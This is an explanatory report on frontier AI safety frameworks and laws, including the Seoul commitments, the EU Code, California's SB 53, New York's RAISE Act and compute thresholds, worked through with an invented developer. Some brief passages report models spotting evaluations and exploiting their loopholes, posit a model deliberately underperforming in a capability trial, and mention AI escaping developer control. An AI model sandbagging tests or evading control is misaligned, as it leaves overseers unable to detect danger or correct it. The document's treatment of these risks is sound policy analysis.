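# Public frameworks for frontier AI safety: what developers and governments commit to, and how company policies fit in

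## What a public framework for frontier AI safety is

A public framework for frontier AI safety is a set of safety duties or promises for the developers of the most capable AI models. A government or an international process writes the text, negotiates it, or convenes the companies that agree to it. Some frameworks are statutes, and others are short lists of promises that companies made at a summit or at the White House. Most build on an earlier kind of document, the company safety framework, in which a developer explains how it finds, limits and makes decisions about severe risks from its own models.

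### The models and the risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract. Which models qualify changes as better ones are released. In July 2023, the US government gathered a first set of promises from AI companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited some of them to models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. None of the three would count as frontier today. A law needs a firmer definition, so each adds its own test, usually the amount of computing power used to train the model.

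The severe risks at issue are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the control of the people responsible for it. Governments singled out misuse, cybersecurity and control as frontier risks in the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first AI Safety Summit, held in England in November 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, has the same focus.

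California's legislature put numbers on "severe". Its frontier AI safety law is SB 53, of which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident, with a frontier model as a material cause, that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

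- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition.

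The evidence for these risks is uneven. On biology, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards (measures that lower a risk, such as refusing dangerous requests or restricting access). The companies did so because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that they would. On cyberattack, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. Loss of control differs from both because it needs no malicious person, and Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction.

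### How a company safety framework works

A company safety framework uses conditional reasoning. The developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and compares the result with a risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it must act. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and if the safeguards are not good enough, it stops.

Larkfield, an invented company, has a framework with a threshold for biology. It will act if a model at least doubles the share of biology graduates who can plan the production of a dangerous virus. Before release, it recruits two groups of 50 graduates and asks them to plan the production of a harmless stand-in. One group has a search engine, and 5 of its members write a plan that expert graders accept. The other group also has the new model, and 15 of its members succeed. The share has tripled, from 10% to 30%, so the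 model is over the threshold. Larkfield trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter that catches them. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because a thief could copy them and strip out the refusals. Then it pays outside specialists to try to get around these protections. Larkfield releases the model if they fail and holds it back if they succeed.

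Larkfield made many judgements. It chose a doubling as its threshold rather than a rise of a tenth, assumed that skill with a harmless stand-in predicts skill with the real thing, and decided how long the specialists would have. The test may also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. If Larkfield's model had performed below its ability during the trial, the second group might have scored 6 instead of 15, and Larkfield would have added no safeguard.

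Much of the difference between public frameworks comes down to who makes these judgements and who may overrule them.

### From company policy to law

The White House commitments of July 2023 came slightly before the company frameworks. The fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The signatories promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they did not name a result that would oblige them to stop.

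The companies supplied that part themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its "AI safety levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in several categories of risk and made release depend on a model's rating after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which used "critical capability levels" as thresholds, in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

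A few days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) from 16 companies at the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments drew openly on the earlier policies. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju presented them as a way to spread practices like the Preparedness Framework. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the same announcement but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

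Governments split over that last point. The UK had hosted the first summit and set up a government evaluator (a public body that tests frontier models), the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that, unlike the EU, the UK refrained from regulating frontier development. The EU's AI Act of 2024 put binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the EU added a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code) covers severe risks.

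In the United States, the states moved first. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the later SB 53, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group of experts, whose final report of June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the idea came from the major developers, which had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently.

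New York's legislature repeated that finding almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, in a form that asked less of developers than the bill the legislature had passed. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the change partly to pressure from the technology industry. An amendment of 27 March 2026 brought the act closer still to California's law, though marked differences remain, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie includes Connecticut among the states with such laws, though its law is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

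The federal government still relies on voluntary measures. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design, by 1 August, a scheme under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the White House accord), a promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make such measures mandatory, but Tam notes that none has become law. International opinion has also shifted toward voluntary measures. The declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi summit stressed "industry-led voluntary measures",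 the news site MeriTalk reported.

### Four kinds of commitment

These instruments bind a developer in four different ways, and one instrument can combine several of them.

A **voluntary promise**, such as the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, creates no legal duty of its own. The accord's signatories presented it as "morally binding", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. A company that breaks such a promise may lose reputation, customers or a government's goodwill, but the promise itself carries no fine. Promises can also cover companies that no single legislature could easily bring under one rule. The Seoul signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates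 alongside the large American developers. A promise can also prepare the way for law, and the accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to codify its steps over time.

A **code that serves as evidence of compliance** gives developers an optional way to meet a binding duty. The AI Act requires, in general terms, that developers of the most capable models assess and reduce certain risks, and the EU Code describes in detail how they can do so. A developer that signs the code and follows it can point to that when the regulator asks how it complies. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still meet the duty and show by other means that it does.

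A **duty to publish and follow one's own rules** gives a company's document legal force. SB 53 imposes this duty on large frontier developers, defined as frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. Developers decide where to set the thresholds. The RAISE Act lists the same ten subjects and lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

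Analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. There is therefore a reasonable case for letting companies set and publish their own thresholds, which avoids fixing them in law while the science is immature. However, this gives companies an incentive to write vague commitments, because precise and demanding ones are easier for a prosecutor to enforce and so expose more careful developers to greater legal risk. SB 53 reduces this problem somewhat by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

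Finally, **the state itself sets the content of some duties**, and the company has no say over the standard. California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York will require a report within 72 hours. The Illinois audit is another example. Most of these duties concern reporting and checking. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act bars a developer from releasing a model above a set level of danger, and the law firm Pillsbury writes that the June 2026 order "stops short of creating a mandatory approval regime".

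Suppose the outside specialists bypassed Larkfield's safeguards and Larkfield released the model anyway. The consequences would depend on which commitments or laws applied. If Larkfield had made only the Seoul commitments, it would have broken its word and could expect criticism. If it had signed the EU Code, it would have weakened its best evidence of compliance and would have to answer to a regulator under the AI Act. As a large frontier developer in California, it would have broken the law by breaking its own rule.

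Suppose instead that Larkfield had set its threshold at a fivefold increase. The model is just as dangerous, but a tripling no longer reaches the threshold. Releasing the model would not violate SB 53, provided that Larkfield followed the rest of its framework and told the truth about the risk. A European regulator could still ask whether such a high threshold satisfies the AI Act. And if the model later caused a catastrophe, California's 15-day reporting deadline would apply regardless of what Larkfield had written in its framework.

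### The main instruments

A text's publication date often differs from the date when anyone must act on it. The June 2026 order instructs federal agencies but lets developers choose whether to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it builds, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The White House accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the companies met officials and agreed the dates below, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

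| Instrument | Date | Author | Legal status | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023; more companies joined in September 2023 | US government and seven companies at first | Voluntary promise | From signature, until regulation covers substantially the same issues |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments with 16 companies | Voluntary promise | Frameworks due before the Paris summit of February 2025 |
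| EU Code | July 2025 | Independent experts whom the European Commission convened | Voluntary code that serves as evidence of compliance with the binding AI Act | The act's duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | California legislature | Law: duty to publish and follow one's own rules, plus duties the state sets | 1 January 2026 |
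| RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | New York legislature | Law: duty to publish and follow one's own rules, plus duties the state sets | 1 January 2027 |
| June 2026 order | 2 June 2026 | US president | Instruction to federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Access scheme due by 1 August 2026 |
| SB 315 | 2026 | Illinois legislature | Law, including an audit duty the state sets | Main duties, including annual audits, from 2028 |
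| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | US president and six companies | Voluntary promise | Internal team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards and a first board review by 31 January 2027 |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the original signatories of all three sets of voluntary promises, and a later promise does not cancel an earlier one. Only the White House commitments of 2023 have a stated end point, which is when regulation arrives on "substantially the same issues". A few states have passed laws but Congress has not, so a company and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether that point has come.

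## Working out which rules apply to a developer

A developer can work out most of its obligations from four facts: where it offers the model, how much computing power it used in training, how much it earned last year, and what it has signed. This section again uses Larkfield, the invented company with the biology threshold, as an example, now with figures for its model and accounts.

### Where the model is offered

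Where a company is based matters little. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. New York's law, in the final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so it applies to a model trained in Texas and sold to a single bank in Manhattan. California's definitions include no location test. A law firm's comparison on the legal publisher Mondaq concludes that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which means effectively every major frontier developer in the world. A foreign developer could contest that reading, but to be sure of avoiding the laws it would have to block users in three large states.

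Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI.

The rules are harder to apply to a company that downloads someone else's model and trains it further. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that lightly adapts another developer's very large model probably does not qualify. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the modified version if the extra training takes more than a third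 of the computing power used to train the original.

In Europe, a model's release date also affects when its developer must comply. Developers of models released since 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, while developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How much computing power trained it

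The laws measure training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. For most current models, a developer can estimate the total for the main training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these active parameters count.

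Larkfield's model has 4 × 10^11 active parameters, and Larkfield trained it on 3 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's model is at seven times that threshold and crossed it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 14% of the way through the run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a run of this size knows before training begins that it will cross the threshold, so it should not wait for the run to finish before notifying the Commission.

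Larkfield may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities that the act is concerned with. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as the rough mark for a general-purpose model. A developer whose model falls between the two figures still has duties on documentation and copyright, but the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Legal summaries, including the comparison on Mondaq, sometimes wrongly describe 10^25 as the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model, and a developer relying on them could overlook its documentation and copyright duties.

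**The state test.** California, New York and Illinois all set the line at 10^26 FLOP, so Larkfield's model falls short at this stage. Larkfield then improves it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the answers that scored well. This takes another 4 × 10^25 FLOP:

7.2 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP

The model is now over the compute threshold, because SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the total. The other two states have the same rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of the two earlier laws.

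None of the three state definitions specifies whether the computing power used to generate answers during reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, or only the computing power used to train the model on those answers. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six. If only training counts, Larkfield's reinforcement learning falls from 4 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its total is 1.02 × 10^26, just 2% over the threshold. For a slightly smaller run, the counting method would determine whether the law applied. The cautious course is to count both, which is in line with the Commission's guidelines, since they include the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

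A developer can also come under California's law before its model reaches 10^26 FLOP, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to reach that threshold. If Larkfield planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, it became a frontier developer on the first day of the main run. If it decided on the extra training only after seeing the results, it became one then. New York's law uses the same words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also covers a person who initiates training but leaves out the phrase about intention, so it is less clear whether it covers a developer whose model is unfinished.

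### How much the company earns

The state laws require every frontier developer, whatever its size, to publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall only on large frontier developers. The $500 million test is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates.

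Suppose that Larkfield had revenue of $180 million in 2026. As an independent company, it would not be a large frontier developer in 2027. If a logistics group with revenue of $400 million controlled it, their combined revenue would be $580 million and Larkfield would qualify. The definitions do not limit revenue to AI products or to sales in the state. Only affiliates' revenue is added to the developer's, and an affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. If a cloud company held a minority stake in Larkfield without controlling it, the cloud company's revenue would not count.

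| Instrument | Larkfield stops at 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $180 million | 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, group revenue of $580 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| SB 53 | None | Basic duties | Basic duties, safety framework and summaries of internal-use risk |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | None | Basic duties | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
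| SB 315, main duties from 2028 | None | Basic duties | As in California, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and an annual audit |

The EU column stays the same because the AI Act has no revenue test for systemic risk, so a company with no sales has the same core duties as Google.

According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For example, a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million of it on training and sold nothing would have met the earlier test, but under the final law it has only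 the basic duties.

Two more dates matter to a company close to the revenue line. In Illinois, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027, a year before it must have a safety framework. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which gives outsiders one way to check whether a company accepts that the law applies to it.

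### The federal cyber test

The June 2026 order uses a different kind of test, based on a model's cyber capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure or revenue test, and it does not mention biological weapons.

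Larkfield cannot work out for itself whether its model qualifies under this order, because the benchmark is secret. It can ask the government about a model under development, and the government may share its assessment. A small model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities could meet the test while Larkfield's far larger one does not. Designation creates no duty and only makes the voluntary access scheme available.

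### What the company has signed

Voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that made them, so a company should check the signatory lists as well as the statutes. The Seoul commitments cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. They include no numerical test, and each signatory judges for itself which of its models qualify. A company that signed in 2024 and has since fallen behind its competitors could reasonably say that its new models are not covered. The White House accord applies to the six companies whose leaders signed it.

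Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The AI Act still applies to any model that either company offers in the EU if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Korea, China, Japan and the G7

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns transparency and "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and hiring, but it also has a safety provision for very large models. Its implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be. A company whose model meets all of these conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks over the life of the system and set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean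 users, and foreign companies above certain size limits must appoint a representative in the country. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Larkfield's finished model is above the compute threshold, so the company would have to check whether it meets the other conditions if it offered the model in Korea.

China has no equivalent compute test. Its main binding rules, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The criteria include upholding core socialist values, avoiding discrimination and being adequately reliable. Under these rules, a company can need an assessment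 for a modest chatbot but may not need one for a much more capable model that only its own engineers use.

In China, severe risks appear mainly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team issued in 2024 and updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it creates no duty to set a risk threshold. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess safety before release and to keep testing throughout a model's life. A July 2025 update added a commitment to assess misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. Zhang and colleagues read that phrase only as a possible reference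 to catastrophic misuse, which seems appropriately cautious.

The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western company framework was published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. It is a model that developers can choose to adopt. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make such policies compulsory for frontier developers. They point out that existing rules already require assessment before deployment, though mostly for harms related to content and security.

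Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance. The Act has no fines and no special category for frontier models. Japan also led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced an International Code of Conduct in October 2023. The code is open to any organisation that develops advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing information on capabilities and limits, and investing in security. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme in which organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. The answers are self-reported, and the OECD published the first ones in April 2025.

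The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, so Larkfield could offer its model there subject only to general law, such as data protection law, and to any commitments it had made at Seoul or agreed with the AI Security Institute.

### What each test misses

Compute is a popular test because developers can estimate it before training starts, from the rough size of the model and the amount of data they plan to use, so they know which rules to prepare for. Computing power is also expensive, so a compute threshold excludes most small companies and university groups without anyone having to examine their models. However, the threshold does not establish whether a particular model is dangerous or safe.

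Over time, a fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models and miss others that it should cover. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but the comparison on Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be well behind the leaders of their time. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 may later need far less and fall below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

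Distillation is the clearest gap in the compute thresholds. A developer uses a large model's output to train a small one, which can keep much of the large model's skill in a chosen area. If Larkfield's large model generates 10^13 tokens and Larkfield trains a small model with 3 × 10^10 active parameters on them, the training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per active parameter of the large model per token. Even if both count, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold and about a tenth of the American one.

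New York tried to close this gap but later dropped the attempt. The first print of the RAISE bill, on the New York State Senate's website, included any model that a developer made by applying distillation to a frontier model. According to Mondaq, the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 kept the clause only for cases where the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The final text has no such clause. The $5 million version would have raised the same counting problem as reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour for a processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training Larkfield's small model costs about $2.5 million and having the big model write the data costs about $11 million, so the clause would have applied only if the cost of writing the data counted.

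A capability test accounts for distillation because it measures what the small model can do. But nobody can run the test until the model at least partly exists, and the result depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. A secret test such as the NSA's is harder to train against, but developers can't plan around it. A narrow test misses abilities outside its scope.

Revenue gives some indication of whether a company can afford compliance staff and outside assessors, but very little about its models. A revenue test leaves out well-funded laboratories with no product, and because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue, it applies late to companies that grow quickly. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

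The EU has the most flexible arrangement on paper, though how flexible it is in practice depends on whether the Commission uses its powers. Compute serves as a first filter, but the Commission can add or remove individual models and amend the threshold. California made its bill less flexible during drafting. Analysts for the California State Assembly record that amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and only the legislature can change them. The review must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since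 outsiders can rarely see how much a developer used. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with training techniques.

Rules triggered by release can also miss models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties apply when a developer places a model on the market, and its recitals exclude models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The state laws apply earlier, from training. A large frontier developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, and the company must send the state summaries of its assessments. If Larkfield is independent and earns $180 million, however, it can use its 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. It would still have to report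 a critical safety incident, and its first transparency report would be due when it gave the model to an outside customer.

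## Writing the safety framework that public rules require

Once a developer knows which rules apply to it, its first large task is usually to write a safety framework. The Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the three state laws all call for one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules from the think tank CSIS, lists safety frameworks among four measures common enough to form an "emerging global baseline". The commitments, the Code and the laws differ much more in what the framework must contain and how much of it the company may decide.

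### The eight Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the Seoul text, has a preamble and eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. The preamble commits the companies to publishing a framework and following current best practices, such as protecting unreleased weights from insiders and encouraging outsiders to report flaws. A company may change how it meets the commitments as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports that four more signatories have joined since the summit and that twelve companies have published a framework.

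Five commitments come under the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

Commitment I is to assess a model's risks throughout its life. A company must do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Larkfield could keep this promise even if it left its biology trial until training had finished, although the model would already be worth stealing by then. The assessment should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider, "as appropriate", internal and external test results, including those of the company's home government.

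Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitors how close its models are to them. It should explain its choice of thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold can be based on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the context in which a model is used, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. Companies should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, and can decide for themselves who else counts as trusted.

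Under Commitment III, a company explains how it will choose safeguards and put them in place. The text gives two examples, changing how a model behaves and applying "robust security controls" to unreleased weights, but sets no minimum for either.

Commitment IV is the most demanding. A company sets out what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold, and it continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme case, it does not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitment does not include the qualifier "as appropriate", but the company still makes the judgement itself, against a threshold it chose.

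Under Commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments, and to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards. The text doesn't specify an amount or a share of budget, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken this commitment.

The second outcome, accountability, contains only Commitment VI. Companies promise to adhere to the first five commitments, keep their internal governance under review and assign roles with "sufficient" resources. The commitment does not require them to involve the board or to keep safety staff separate from the people who want to release the model.

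The last two commitments concern transparency. Under Commitment VII, a company publishes how it is carrying out the other six. It may withhold information if publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company therefore can't withhold information just because it is a trade secret. Larkfield would have a good reason to withhold the exact questions in its biology trial, but not the share of graduates who succeeded. However, Larkfield itself decides whether the harm from publishing is disproportionate to the benefit. It should still share what it withholds from the public with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate".

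Commitment VIII is to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess the company's risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involves none of these groups can meet the commitment by saying so.

The eight Seoul commitments use the phrase "as appropriate" four times, three of them in passages about involving outsiders, but do not define it. The EU Code also uses "appropriate" often, but defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. If a signatory skips a step as inappropriate, the regulator can ask why the step was unnecessary.

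### What the EU Code and the state laws require

The EU Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much longer. A signatory's framework must describe its processes for assessing and reducing risk at a high level, and it must also contain:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick, lighter tests;
- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
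- the safeguards it would need at each tier of risk;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- an account of whether and how outside input, including from governments, affects its decisions to proceed;
- the allocation of responsibility within the company, and the process for updating the document.

The state laws don't require this forecast. In it, Larkfield might write that it sees a 70% chance of training such a model between March and December 2028, and it would have to give its assumptions.

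The deadline can also fall early. Suppose Larkfield notifies the Commission on the first day of a 100-day training run because it knows the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It must approve its framework within four weeks, when the run is little more than a quarter complete. Larkfield therefore has to choose its criteria before it knows what the finished model can do, which makes it harder to set them just above the model's results. It can revise the criteria later, but it must record what it changed and why. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of approval.

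The state laws rely on a list of ten elements. In the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, six of them correspond to the rows of the table below. The other four are:

- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
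- updating the framework;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.

New York and Illinois adopted the same ten elements, but New York introduces them with different wording. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each element, and Illinois uses the same verb for the duty that begins in 2028. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a prosecutor there would have a stronger case against a general statement of policy. A company can write one framework for all three states if it follows New York's wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard.

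| Element | EU Code | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess four named risks in every case (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and look for others. Test the model with at least state-of-the-art methods and estimate the probability and severity of harm. | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. |
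| Mitigation | Apply safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and reassess the risk afterwards. | Describe how the company applies safeguards in response to its assessments. |
| Security of model weights | Name the attackers to defend against, and meet 25 security objectives through listed measures or equivalents. | Describe the practices that secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders. |
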